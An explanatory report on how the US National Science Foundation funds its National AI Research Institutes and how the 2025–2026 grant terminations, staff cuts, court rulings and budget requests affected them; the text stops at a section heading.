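# The NSF National AI Research Institutes and the 2025 Federal Science Cuts

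## How NSF funds its AI institutes, and where cuts can reach them

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent federal agency that Congress created in 1950 to fund research and education in most fields of science and engineering. It makes awards to more than 2,000 universities, schools, companies and other research organisations, and runs no laboratories of its own. It supplies about a quarter of federal support for basic research at American academic institutions. By its own figures, it receives about 55,000 proposals a year and funds about 11,000.

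Since 2020, NSF has funded AI institutes through its National AI Research Institutes program. Each is a research centre run jointly by several universities, usually on about $20 million over five years. In 2025 the Trump administration terminated many NSF grants, cut the agency's staff and proposed to reduce its budget by more than half, while insisting that AI remained a priority. These policies conflict when applied to the institutes. An institute's funding can be stopped at several points, so finding out which policy prevailed requires knowing how the money gets there.

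### What an institute does and who pays for it

NSF expects each institute to do both foundational and "use-inspired" research. Foundational research develops theory and methods that do not depend on any one application. Use-inspired research develops new methods within a field that needs them, such as farming, chemistry or weather forecasting. Each institute also trains students and works with companies, public agencies and other outside groups. One university leads the institute, holds the award and passes shares of the money, called subawards, to the other participating institutions.

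The Institute for Learning-enabled Optimization at Scale, or TILOS, is a typical case. Optimization is the mathematics of finding the best choice among very many options, and TILOS researchers combine it with machine learning. UC San Diego, the lead university, expected the work to bring faster chip design, wireless networks that use less energy, and self-driving cars that interact better with pedestrians. *NSF makes $20 Million investment in Optimization-focused AI Research Institute*, an announcement from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists the other members as MIT, National University in San Diego, the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Texas at Austin and Yale. Intel pays part of the cost.

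Institutes that start in the same year form a cohort. NSF counted seven in 2020, eleven in 2021 and seven in 2023. Two more, both for astronomy, followed in 2024, co-sponsored by the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. In July 2025 NSF announced five further awards. Three of these continued institutes from 2020, according to the list from AIVO, the organisation that links the institutes. The other two raised the national total from 27 to the 29 reported by Griffin (2026) in *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes*.

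NSF does not fix the size of a cohort in advance. In its call for the second competition, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (NSF 20-604), it planned about eight awards totaling $128–160 million. It then announced eleven, totaling $220 million. NSF listed that cohort's partners as the Department of Agriculture, the Department of Homeland Security, Google, Amazon, Intel and Accenture. For 2023, Scientific Computing World listed the partners as IBM, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Education and Defense.

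These partners do not all pay in the same way, and the differences matter for any account of cuts:

- USDA can issue and manage awards itself. Its research arm, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, is the sole listed funder of some institutes, so a cut at NSF would not directly touch their money, while a cut at USDA would.
- Other federal agencies transfer funds to NSF, which combines them with its own and makes the award.
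- Companies make donations to NSF for the same purpose.
- The Simons Foundation signs a separate award with each astronomy institute, worth up to $10 million, alongside an NSF award of up to $10 million.

### The award terms

NSF opens each competition with a solicitation, a published call that sets the themes, deadlines and award sizes. The first was *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (NSF 20-503), published in 2019, and the latest, published in 2023, has the same title (NSF 23-610). Award terms barely changed between the two, at $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, or about $4 million a year.

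NSF funds each institute through a cooperative agreement, under which the agency stays involved in the work after awarding the money. NSF oversees the institute, may send evaluators to visit, and writes a funding schedule into the agreement's special conditions.

In both calls, NSF made each year's support depend on a satisfactory annual review and stated that "all funding is subject to availability." The $20 million in a press release is therefore a planned total that the university does not yet have and NSF has not guaranteed.

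The review criteria also exposed the institutes to cuts. In both calls, NSF planned to judge institutes each year on research, education, knowledge transfer and "broadening participation", which means bringing in groups that are under-represented in science. Every full proposal for an institute had to include a plan for broadening participation. In April 2025, NSF began to terminate awards for diversity work that no longer fitted its priorities, which left the institutes under agreements that had required work the agency now disfavoured.

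Neither call mentions renewal. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, which Congress enacted in January 2021, after the first cohort had started, allows it. The statute sets an initial period of five years, after which an institute "may apply" for further five-year periods. The head of the agency "may grant" them after merit review, so no institute has a right to a second term. The same provision requires NSF's director to set up the program, but only as far as Congress appropriates money for it.

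### How the money arrives

When NSF obligates money to an award, it makes a legally binding commitment of a stated sum, which the university draws on as it spends. NSF obligates an institute's $20 million in installments over the life of the agreement.

TILOS began in November 2021 with $3,628,447. By late September 2024, almost three years into its five-year term, HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award data, listed a total of $17,614,003. By August 21, 2025, the total was $20,114,003. These figures come from HigherGov rather than NSF's own award record, and the two totals do not show the date or size of each instalment. When the cuts began in early 2025, NSF had at most about $2.5 million of TILOS's money left to withhold, an eighth of the total, and it obligated that money too.

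Part of the TILOS money came from donations rather than taxpayers. HigherGov's breakdown by account, which covers only about half of the 2024 total, includes $1,000,000 from NSF's donations account, presumably from Intel.

Other institutes in the 2021 cohort were in much the same position. According to HigherGov, Georgia Tech's institute for optimization started with $4,830,057 and had $19,676,744 by September 2025, and an institute at North Carolina State University had about $19.8 million.

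Cuts could take far more from newer awards. The University of Colorado Boulder's institute on AI in classrooms began a new five-year agreement in September 2025. AI Analytics' *AI Institute for Student AI Teaming*, a copy of the award record, lists an estimated total of $20 million and obligations of $8 million. The remaining $12 million depends on future reviews and budgets. HigherGov's figures show that NSF funding for the University of Texas astronomy institute, from the 2024 cohort, had risen from $3 million to $4.5 million, out of a possible $10 million.

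Program-wide annual totals are a poor guide to whether the institutes have been cut. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), a White House report to Congress, put federal investment in the institutes at an estimated $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, with $72.3 million projected for 2025. Spending fell by about 40 percent in 2024 even though nobody was cutting the program, because a new cohort had started in 2023 and USDA, for one, had made large payments up front. A low total in a later year could reflect the same timing, so it isn't enough to show a cut.

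### Where an institute can lose money

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, which is only a proposal. Congress then passes an appropriation, the law that provides money for the fiscal year from October 1 to September 30. A request to halve NSF's budget therefore doesn't by itself reduce an institute's funding. A smaller appropriation might, but Congress gives NSF most of its research money in one large account and the agency decides how to divide it, so NSF could maintain the institutes' funding when its budget shrinks or reduce it when its budget is stable.

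NSF can withhold an instalment from an individual institute if it finds the institute's progress unsatisfactory or lacks the funds. The agreement stays in force, and the institute continues with the money it already has. Termination ends the award before its planned end date, and the university loses both the remaining instalments and most of the obligated money it has not yet spent. Termination was the greater danger for an institute like TILOS in 2025, because NSF had already obligated nearly all its money.

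In a freeze, the government suspends grants to a whole university, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. Payments stop, but the funds remain obligated. If the frozen university leads an institute, every partner that relies on a subaward may go unpaid. The effect of freezing a partner university is less certain, because its share comes from the lead university and not directly from NSF.

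Partners can also leave. In the 2023 call, NSF noted that the other federal agencies had made no "firm commitment" to fund institutes. But a year without partner money is weak evidence that a partner has withdrawn. The National Science and Technology Council's report lists USDA funding for the University of Minnesota's institute as $8 million for 2023, nothing for 2024 and $4 million requested for 2025. For Washington State University's institute, it lists $8 million for 2023, $4 million for 2024 and nothing requested for 2025.

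NSF can also cut an institute's funding through non-renewal, which means deciding not to fund another term after an award has run its planned course. Non-renewal leaves an institute without NSF money, as termination does, but a count of terminated grants will not include it. The TILOS award was due to end on October 31, 2026, and those at Georgia Tech and North Carolina State a month earlier, so the question of renewal came well after the terminations of spring 2025 for these institutes.

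A no-cost extension gives a university more time to spend money already awarded, but no new money. The end date in the award database becomes later, so the institute looks active even though it may be spending the last of its funds.

Finally, NSF can choose not to hold another competition. This takes nothing from existing institutes, but the program shrinks as their awards expire. A delay is hard to distinguish from an end to the competitions. In the 2023 call, NSF estimated that it would announce the last group of awards in April 2025, but it announced them at the end of July. Granted AI's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, a copy of NSF's program page, lists the status as "Waiting for new publication", which could mean either a pause or an end.

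Each kind of loss leaves its traces in a different place:

| Kind of loss | Where to look for it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller appropriation | The appropriations act, then NSF's spending plan for the year | How much of the reduction falls on the institutes |
| Withheld instalment | The award's obligation history | Whether the money is late, refused or not yet due |
| Termination | The notice to the university, lists of terminated awards, an end date moved forward | Whether an appeal or a court later restored the award |
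| Freeze on a university | Suspension letters, court filings, payments that stop while obligations stand | Which of the institute's activities stopped |
| Partner's withdrawal | The partner's own budget and award records | Whether NSF made up the difference |
| Non-renewal | No new award after the old one ends, or a statement from the institute | Whether the institute applied and lost, or never applied |
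| No new competition | NSF's program page and its published calls | Whether NSF has delayed the program or dropped it |

### Main events at NSF, February 2025 to January 2026

- February 2025: NSF dismisses probationary employees and other staff.
- April 2025: NSF begins terminating grants that it considers out of line with its priorities.
- April 2025: NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigns.
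- May 2025: The White House proposes to cut NSF's budget for fiscal year 2026 by more than half.
- July 29, 2025: NSF announces $100 million for five AI institutes and a hub to connect the network.
- Late July 2025: NSF suspends grants to the University of California, Los Angeles.
- August 2025: A federal judge orders NSF to restore the Los Angeles grants.
- October 1, 2025: Appropriations lapse, and a government shutdown halts most of NSF's work until mid-November.
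- January 2026: NSF's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 becomes law.

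## What budget documents and official statements said about AI

In early May 2025, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by $4.7 billion, or more than half, for the fiscal year beginning that October. It exempted AI and quantum information science, describing their funding as "maintained at current levels". According to Michigan Public's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation* (2025), the White House aimed the cuts at climate, clean energy, "woke" social and behavioral science, and fields it considered low priority.

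### The request for fiscal year 2026

NSF published the details on May 30 in its *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025), which proposed a total of $3.90 billion, 57 percent below the agency's $9.06 billion plan for 2024. The chapter on AI, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives $655.23 million for the field, up from $635.65 million in 2024. The White House's description was fair by that measure, since AI funding would have risen 3 percent over two years, before inflation. AI's share of NSF's budget would have grown from 7 percent to almost 17 percent, while funding for everything else would have fallen by 61 percent.

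NSF has no separate account for AI. It calculates its AI total by adding up funding for AI-related work across its directorates, the divisions that each fund a group of fields, so the total depends partly on what NSF decides to count. NSF warns that the amounts may overlap with those reported for other topics.

NSF also proposed to move AI money between fields. According to NSF's *Summary Tables*, AI spending in the computing directorate would have fallen by 17 percent, from $342 million to $285 million. It would have risen from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from about $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences. The proposal apparently favoured using AI in other sciences over developing it within computer science.

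Other computing research would have been cut far more deeply. The computing directorate's total budget would have fallen from $989 million to $346 million, while AI's share would have risen from about a third to more than four-fifths. That would have left about $62 million for computing research that NSF doesn't count as AI, down from $647 million.

### How much was for the institutes

In the AI chapter, NSF gave no figure for the institutes but promised them "continued support," which it called central to its investments in fundamental research. It repeated the promise almost word for word a year later.

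The only program-wide figures are the National Science and Technology Council's annual totals, which predate the cuts and appear to include the five institutes that USDA funds. Without the USDA amounts, the totals are $78.5 million for 2023, $61 million for 2024 and a projected $68.3 million for 2025. The institutes outside USDA cost less than a tenth of what NSF planned to spend on AI in 2024. NSF could have ended its support for all of them and still met its AI target by raising its other AI spending by about a tenth.

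NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) came closer to giving a figure. It projected spending of about $200 million on all of NSF's research-centre programs in 2027. NSF had supported about 120 centres in 2025, including 22 AI institutes. At the usual rate of about $4 million a year each, the institutes would need $88 million. That would leave little more than $1 million for each of the other centres, unless NSF closed many of them or let their awards run out. Even if the promise of continued support was sincere, it could be hard to keep on that budget.

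The institutes also depend on contributions from almost every NSF directorate, not just computing, and from outside partners. A directorate that loses two-thirds of its budget has good reason to stop contributing, even if the agency's leaders favour the program.

### Official statements of priority

On April 18, 2025, two weeks before the White House budget request, NSF issued a statement of priorities telling researchers that efforts to broaden participation in science must create opportunities for all Americans and not favour some groups over others. NSF then cited these priorities when it terminated grants. The institutes' required plans for broadening participation were therefore a liability, even though AI was a favoured field.

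The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In its 2027 budget request, NSF interpreted the plan as supporting fundamental research, which the agency said would help AI serve the public as well as near-term markets. NSF also cited the plan as the reason for funding Programmable Cloud Labs, AI-enabled laboratories for testing new technologies.

NSF linked new spending on the institutes to the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The president launched the Mission by executive order in November 2025. NSF said the new spending would go to AI for science and to work combining AI with quantum research. An institute on classroom teaching or elder care would not obviously fit either theme.

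NSF presented its July 2025 institute awards as aligned with the Action Plan. The plan helped the institutes politically, but it came with no appropriation, and NSF could cite it equally well for other AI programs.

### What Congress enacted, and the request for 2027

Congress rejected most of the proposed cut. Senate appropriators had backed $9.0 billion for NSF in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. According to NSF's figures, the appropriation enacted in January 2026 provided $8.75 billion, less than 1 percent below the year before.

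The main research account, which funds most of NSF's awards, stayed at $7,176.5 million for the third year in a row. Congress cut the education account by a fifth, from $1,172 million to $938 million, but NSF still had nearly as much money to award as before. Congress also cut the account for NSF's staff and operations from $448 million to $355 million, the amount the president had requested.

The appropriation did not guarantee that NSF would spend at the usual pace. In spring 2026, APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported that NSF was making awards even more slowly than in 2025, and that every directorate was behind. New awards and competitive renewals were especially low. The autumn shutdown and the late appropriation may explain part of this, so the spring count can't show that NSF withheld the money permanently.

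On April 3, 2026, the administration asked for nearly the same cut again. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) noted that Congress had largely rejected or softened such proposals months earlier. The request would reduce NSF's regular budget to $3.96 billion and provide a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. NSF estimated that it would make about 2,900 competitive awards in 2027, compared with 7,400 in its 2025 plan, and fund 8 percent of proposals, down from 19 percent.

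This time NSF's own figures showed a large cut to AI:

| | NSF's regular budget | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 plan | $9,060 million | $636 million | 7.0% |
| 2025 plan | $8,826 million | $965 million | 10.9% |
| 2026 request | $3,903 million | $655 million | 16.8% |
| 2026 enacted | $8,750 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2027 request | $3,963 million | $655 million | 16.5% |

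NSF requested $655.23 million for AI in both 2025 and 2026. It reported the 2025 request as a 3 percent increase over its 2024 plan. The same amount in 2026 was a 32 percent cut from its 2025 plan. NSF did not explain why its AI total grew by half between the 2024 and 2025 plans. It may have spent more on AI, counted more of its work as AI, or both. Its website gives another figure, "over $700 million" a year.

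The quantum and biotechnology requests were also exactly unchanged, which suggests that NSF carried the numbers over without reconsidering them. The phrase "maintained at current levels" no longer described the proposal, because the administration proposed cutting AI funding by a third, while still protecting it relative to other science.

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) set out questions for a July 22, 2026 hearing on the budget request, with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as the witness. That committee doesn't write the spending bills. Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, and it is unclear what Congress has since decided about NSF's appropriation.

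### Other AI programs

A large AI budget would not necessarily help the institutes, because NSF has many other ways to spend it. On August 4, 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, enough money to fund five institutes for five years. The hubs are meant to give researchers, students and educators access to computing power and data through partnerships of universities, companies, philanthropies, and state and local governments.

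A five-year, $35 million award followed four weeks later for an operations center for the National AI Research Resource, which connects researchers with computing, data and AI models. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators since January 2024. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of UC San Diego, will lead the operations center. The university also leads TILOS, whose institute award was due to end eight weeks after the new award. The new money is for running a national service, so it cannot replace a research award like TILOS's.

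NSF had made a similar choice in 2025, when it committed $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for science. NSF reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA was adding $77 million. NSF's share of the three programs totals $210 million, slightly more than the cost of ten institutes over five years.

None of this shows that NSF took money from the institutes. The programs run over different periods, NSF had only announced a competition for the hubs in August, and institute researchers may well use the computing that the hubs provide. But NSF was clearly able to start large AI programs in 2026, so if it didn't renew an institute, a general shortage of money for AI doesn't fully explain why.

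In *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* (July 2026), Stone, who was performing the director's duties, listed AI research, computing infrastructure, data, automated experiments and workforce training as NSF's contributions to the Genesis Mission.

### Whether NSF can shield AI while cutting other science

The administration's case for concentrating on AI starts from the premise that the budget is limited. In the 2026 request, NSF gave priority to work that would complement private research, drive economic growth and strengthen American technological leadership. It argued that AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology could "reshape the global balance of power". In 2026, the White House similarly said it wanted the country to stay "on the cutting edge" of these technologies, as quoted in Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*.

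NSF wants to complement private research, yet it funds AI, on which companies already spend heavily. NSF says that companies follow near-term markets and leave fundamental questions to others. That is a good reason to fund basic AI research, but it is at least as good a reason to fund mathematics or linguistics, where companies spend much less.

Critics reply that AI depends on the fields the administration wants to cut. AIMBE (2026), a society of medical and biological engineers, credits NSF funding with building the foundation for ChatGPT, Siri and Face ID. The Association of American Universities argues in its *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) that federal funding is critical to staying ahead of China because China's research spending has grown more than twice as fast as America's.

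The best evidence for the critics comes from NSF itself. In the 2026 request, it named the fields that its AI investments would bring together, including computer science, cognitive science, economics, education research, engineering, linguistics, mathematics and philosophy. It then proposed the following cuts from the 2024 plan:

- research on learning: 80 percent
- behavioral and cognitive sciences: 77 percent
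- social and economic sciences: 76 percent
- mathematical sciences: 75 percent
- engineering: 75 percent
- computing: 65 percent

In its 2027 budget request, NSF described its work on advanced materials and manufacturing, which includes semiconductors, as essential to American leadership in AI, but proposed to cut that work by 70 percent from its 2025 plan. It also planned to close the social, behavioral and economic sciences directorate and move only the grants that fit the administration's priorities to other parts of the agency.

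As critics say, no budget line neatly separates AI from the rest of science. It is less clear how much the cuts would slow AI, or when. The AI total includes some work in the affected fields, and for 2026 NSF proposed raising the part in mathematics and the physical sciences from $73 million to $90 million. Much of the research behind today's systems also took decades to produce useful results, so the damage from a cut now might not appear for years.

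Cuts to other NSF grants would probably affect the institutes sooner. The institutes bring AI researchers together with chemists, weather scientists and education specialists, many of whom rely on those grants to pay their students and run their laboratories. An institute could therefore lose collaborators even if it kept its whole award.

### The change to "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, the president issued Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NSF's *Super Intelligence* carries a notice that the agency is updating its communications to use the term "super intelligence", as the order directs. The term usually means AI far more capable than any human, but NSF now applies it to AI in general and says it has funded super intelligence research since the early 1960s.

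The notice concerns wording and announces no change to awards. NSF has been slow to apply the new term consistently. The institutes are still called the National AI Research Institutes, and the link for finding funding "in SI" still searches for "artificial intelligence". Anyone tracking the program's funding after September 2026 will need to look under both names.

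## What the counts of terminated grants and lost staff show

NSF began terminating grants on April 18, 2025, the day it announced its new priorities. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) listed diversity work, environmental justice and misinformation as examples of what the agency would no longer fund, and ruled out appeals. Asked about research centres, NSF said its guidance on broadening participation applied to all current and future awards, so on paper the AI institutes had no exemption.

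### How many grants NSF terminated

In May 2025 NSF published a list of the grants it had terminated. COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*, a notice from an association of social science organisations, gives the totals as of May 21. Ross noted in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (2026) that NSF had not updated the list since June 2025.

The fuller record is Grant Witness, an independent tracker run mostly by volunteers. Noam Ross, a computational researcher, and Scott Delaney, a Harvard epidemiologist, started it in March 2025 to cover health grants and added NSF grants in April. They collect researchers' reports, court filings and official lists, then check them against USAspending, the government's spending database, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025).

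Thimons (2025) used the tracker's data to break down the April terminations in *Tidy Tuesday*, and Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami (2025) used it to cover the year to December in *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution*. Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami warned that the tracker may miss quiet terminations because it relies heavily on people coming forward. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) and Scott's *NSF grant data update* (2026) give the tracker's own later estimates.

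| Date | Source | Grants | Value | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 18–25, 2025 | Thimons | 1,041 terminated | $613 million | Money obligated, including money already spent |
| May 21, 2025 | COSSA | 1,752 terminated | $1.4 billion | Not stated, probably whole awards |
| August 29, 2025 | Physics Today | 1,552 still terminated, 417 "possibly reinstated" | $860 million | Unspent money in grants still terminated |
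| December 2025 | Tarar and colleagues | 1,986 ever terminated | Not stated | – |
| March 23, 2026 | Grant Witness | Not stated | $693 million | Unspent money in grants still terminated |
| June 16, 2026 | Scott | Not stated | $762 million | The same, fixed at the date of first disruption |

The number of terminated grants depends mainly on whether reinstated ones count, and their value depends on whether the total includes money that universities had already spent. For example, NSF had obligated $881,188 to an MIT project on why people believe misinformation, according to The Tech's *The NSF terminates multiple MIT-affiliated grants* (2025), and terminated the grant on April 18, ten weeks before it was due to end. A total of obligated money includes the full amount, though the researchers had presumably spent most of it.

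The estimated loss rose between March and June 2026 largely because Grant Witness changed its method. It began using each grant's unspent balance as of the date NSF first disrupted the grant, so later payments no longer reduced the estimate. NSF terminated hardly any grants during that period.

Some widely quoted figures also combine agencies. Crockett's *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* gives a total of more than 3,800 grants and about $3 billion, but this includes grants from the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research.

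### Grants restored by the courts

On June 23, 2025, a federal judge in California ordered NSF to reinstate grants to University of California researchers that it had terminated by form letter. By the end of the month, NSF had restored 114 awards with their unspent money and original end dates, but it did not add time for the weeks lost. In August, another order restored frozen grants at UCLA, where the government had suspended nearly 800 science grants from NSF and other agencies. Grant Witness calls a grant "possibly reinstated" until it has proof that payments have resumed.

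On May 26, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld part of the June order and reversed the rest in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). The government must keep funding grants that it cut for their diversity content, because those cuts probably violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). The court lifted protection that was based only on the government's use of form letters to terminate grants. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to CBS News's *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). Some reinstated grants may therefore be at risk again, and any count of "currently terminated" grants could still rise.

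### The computing directorate's share

The nine rows in the table of terminations by directorate in Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* add up to 1,043 grants worth about $616 million. The computing directorate, which leads the AI institutes program, accounts for 85 of the grants and $44.6 million, or about 8 percent by number and 7 percent by value. STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) education accounts for 417 grants and $322.7 million, more than half the money.

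The table was still circulating in May 2026, but it describes the situation a year earlier. Five of its rows match Thimons's figures for April 2025 to the dollar. Its values are obligated amounts, so they overstate what researchers lost.

The later terminations were spread differently across fields. In May 2025 NSF ended nearly 200 grants at Harvard as part of a government-wide action against the university, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). That action, like the UCLA freeze, affected research regardless of its subject. The mathematics and physical sciences directorate had 30 terminated grants in the early table, but by the end of August NSF had terminated or reinstated 196. Computing's share may have changed too, so the 8 percent figure is reliable only for April.

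The computing directorate's 85 terminated grants in the April figures averaged about $525,000 each, so a single institute with $17 million obligated would have made up more than a third of their total value.

### Whether NSF terminated any institute

There is no sign that NSF terminated an AI institute's main award in 2025, though the evidence is mostly indirect. The largest grant terminated in April had about $6 million obligated. TILOS, the optimization institute led by UC San Diego, already had $17.6 million obligated, so it can't have been among them. None of the terminated grants had started before February 2021, which rules out the 2020 institutes. At the usual rate of about $4 million a year, the 2023 institutes would probably have passed $6 million as well.

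NSF probably did not terminate either of the two astronomy institutes, although both were small enough to have been on the April list. By September 2025 it had increased its obligations to each of them to $4.5 million, which would have been unlikely after a termination. HigherGov's *NSF-SIMONS AI Institute for the Sky (SKAI Institute)* lists the Northwestern-led institute as ongoing, with its original end date of September 2029, which a termination would have made earlier.

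NSF's list of terminated grants grew by about 700 after April, and these checks don't rule out that some institutes' awards were among the additions. Comparing the list with each institute's award number would show whether any were.

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) is the most revealing case. The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. In its award description, TRAILS promised to expand access to AI education for "historically marginalized and minoritized groups" and named social media platforms as a research focus. Diversity and misinformation were two of NSF's main reasons for terminating grants, so TRAILS would have been an obvious target if NSF had applied its criteria to the institutes by searching for keywords.

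HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* lists the institute's NSF award as ongoing in September 2025, with an end date of May 2028. By then, less than halfway through the five-year award, NSF had obligated $17.2 million of a planned $20 million. In August 2026, TRAILS awarded more than $515,000 in seed grants to five research teams. The institute could therefore still spend money, but the grants don't show whether NSF had sent any more since September 2025.

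### Universities and partner agencies

Institutes could also lose people and money through actions aimed at their universities. Harvard belongs to the MIT-led institute for AI and physics, and Physics Today counted 20 terminated grants in physics and astronomy at Harvard. Harvard's share of the institute's money comes through MIT, so the main risk was to Harvard researchers' separate grants. Harvard was still a partner when NSF renewed the institute in June 2026, according to MIT News.

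Northwestern was more exposed, because it leads SkAI, an astronomy institute. In April 2025 the White House froze $790 million of the university's federal funding. The university's *Update on Federal Funding* reported more than 100 stop-work orders in a single week, mainly in medicine, engineering, and the arts and sciences. But North by Northwestern's *Northwestern federal funding frozen despite “full cooperation” with federal government* tied the freeze to the departments of Agriculture, Defense, Education, and Health and Human Services, and did not mention NSF. By October, SkAI was presenting its research program to a National Academies committee (SkAI Institute, *National AI Institute for the Sky*, 2025). The freeze does not seem to have stopped the institute, although it may have disrupted colleagues who relied on other agencies.

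UCLA is a partner in the other astronomy institute, which the University of Texas at Austin leads. There is no public evidence that the freeze on UCLA's grants stopped its work for the institute.

In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the university's Berkeley campus over alleged failures to disclose foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. Ross noted that NSF had already terminated two of these grants in 2025 and restored them under the court order.

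Cuts at partner agencies are harder to trace. The Education Department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, co-funded two AI institutes. *Rehired researchers, restored contracts* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a Government Accountability Office report on how the department's rush to shrink that office led it to rehire staff and restore contracts at a cost of millions of dollars. The effect on the two AI institutes is unknown. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which co-funds TRAILS, lost 17 percent of its staff, but TRAILS still received money through NSF in 2025.

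### Smaller AI grants

Working on AI did not protect a grant from termination. The New York Times (2025) reported that NSF had terminated a grant held by Casey Fiesler, of the University of Colorado Boulder, for work on AI literacy, or teaching people how AI works and how to judge it. In April 2025, Boulder had 21 terminated grants with $17.2 million in obligated money, the largest amount at any university. Boulder also leads the institute on AI in classrooms, whose new agreement began in September 2025. NSF was evidently willing to cut one AI education project at a university while funding a much larger one there.

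Other favoured fields had similar losses. NSF ended a semiconductor internship program at Portland State University one year into its three-year term. Zhang reported in *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts* (2025) that the program's leader thought the word "Diverse" in its title had attracted attention. At George Mason University, NSF terminated a project to interest students in quantum careers, and the lab had to lay off three researchers before they started. Both projects were about training and recruitment. The institutes do that work too, but alongside a large research program, which may be why NSF treated them differently.

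### Staff losses and reorganisation

In February 2025 NSF dismissed 168 people, about 12 percent of its workforce, according to WTMA's *National Science Foundation Cuts 12 Percent of Workforce* (2025). A spokesperson called them probationary employees, who have fewer job protections. The cuts also included outside experts. Micah Cheatham, NSF's chief management officer, told staff at a meeting that removing these experts was "completely at the agency's discretion", Scientific American reported.

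A court later ruled the government's mass firings of probationary employees illegal but did not order agencies to reinstate many of the people affected. Some federal employees were fired and reinstated several times, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026).

Most later departures were not formal layoffs. More than half of the people who left NSF in 2025 accepted an offer to resign and stay on the payroll for some months. Only four lost their jobs through a formal reduction in force. Estimates of the total loss vary:

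- Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026) gives 18.3 percent between September 2024 and October 2025.
- Zhang gives more than 30 percent after January 2025, using federal personnel data.
- Government Executive's *NSF slashes most career executive roles after shedding one-third of staff* (2025) had already put the loss at a third by July 2025.

Some people who resigned stayed on the payroll until the end of December, which may explain part of the gap. The estimates may also differ in how they count temporary staff.

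Many of the temporary staff are "rotators", academics who leave their universities for a few years to help run NSF's programs. NSF eliminated three-quarters of rotator positions in 2025, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026). Losing program staff is a particular problem for the institutes because of their annual reviews.

NSF was also reorganising. In May 2025 managers told staff they were abolishing all 37 of its divisions, as Science reported in *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions* (2025). A court temporarily blocked the accompanying layoffs. In July NSF eliminated most of its senior career executive posts and demoted or reassigned the people who held them.

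AI fared better in the reorganisation than most fields. NSF (2026) reported in February that it had appointed separate scientific leaders for the president's priority areas, so far only AI and quantum research. Cheatham told NSF's governing board the same month that the agency had about 1,300 staff, "which is too low", and wanted to hire more. The administration then dismissed all 22 board members, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026). NSF's top officials planned to leave by the end of 2026, according to Zhang's *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (2026).

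None of this visibly delayed payments to the institutes in 2025. By September, NSF had obligated 86 percent of TRAILS's planned total and 45 percent of the most it could give SkAI, which was less than a year old. Both were well above what equal yearly payments would have reached by then. But the totals don't show whether an instalment arrived a few months late or how thoroughly NSF reviewed the institutes before paying.

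### What the counts miss

Suspensions like those at Berkeley don't appear in public grant records because they are not final decisions. Ross learned of them from news reports and asked researchers to report others. If NSF had suspended an institute without announcing it, its award record might have looked normal.

The tracker also leaves out non-renewals, according to Grant Witness' *Removal of court-reported reinstatments with no termination* (2026). A count of terminations also excludes awards that NSF never made. By May 2026, Ross described new grants as having "slowed to a trickle", while terminations had almost stopped. A researcher who lost the chance of a new grant could be as badly off as one whose grant NSF had terminated.

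Institutes may also have dropped or reworded work to avoid attention, since from May 2025 universities accepting NSF awards had to certify that they ran no diversity programs in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. TRAILS's original award description emphasised marginalised communities. Its July announcement of new seed grants mentioned encouraging "tech innovation and competitiveness", along with human rights and human flourishing (TRAILS, 2025). SkAI promised a "large and diverse" workforce in its award description, then listed "Collaborative Workforce Development" in its October 2025 presentation. These documents had different purposes and audiences, so the new wording may mean little. Participant numbers and budgets from before and after April 2025 would be better evidence of whether the work itself changed.

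## Which institutes were renewed, which was not, and what new competitions followed

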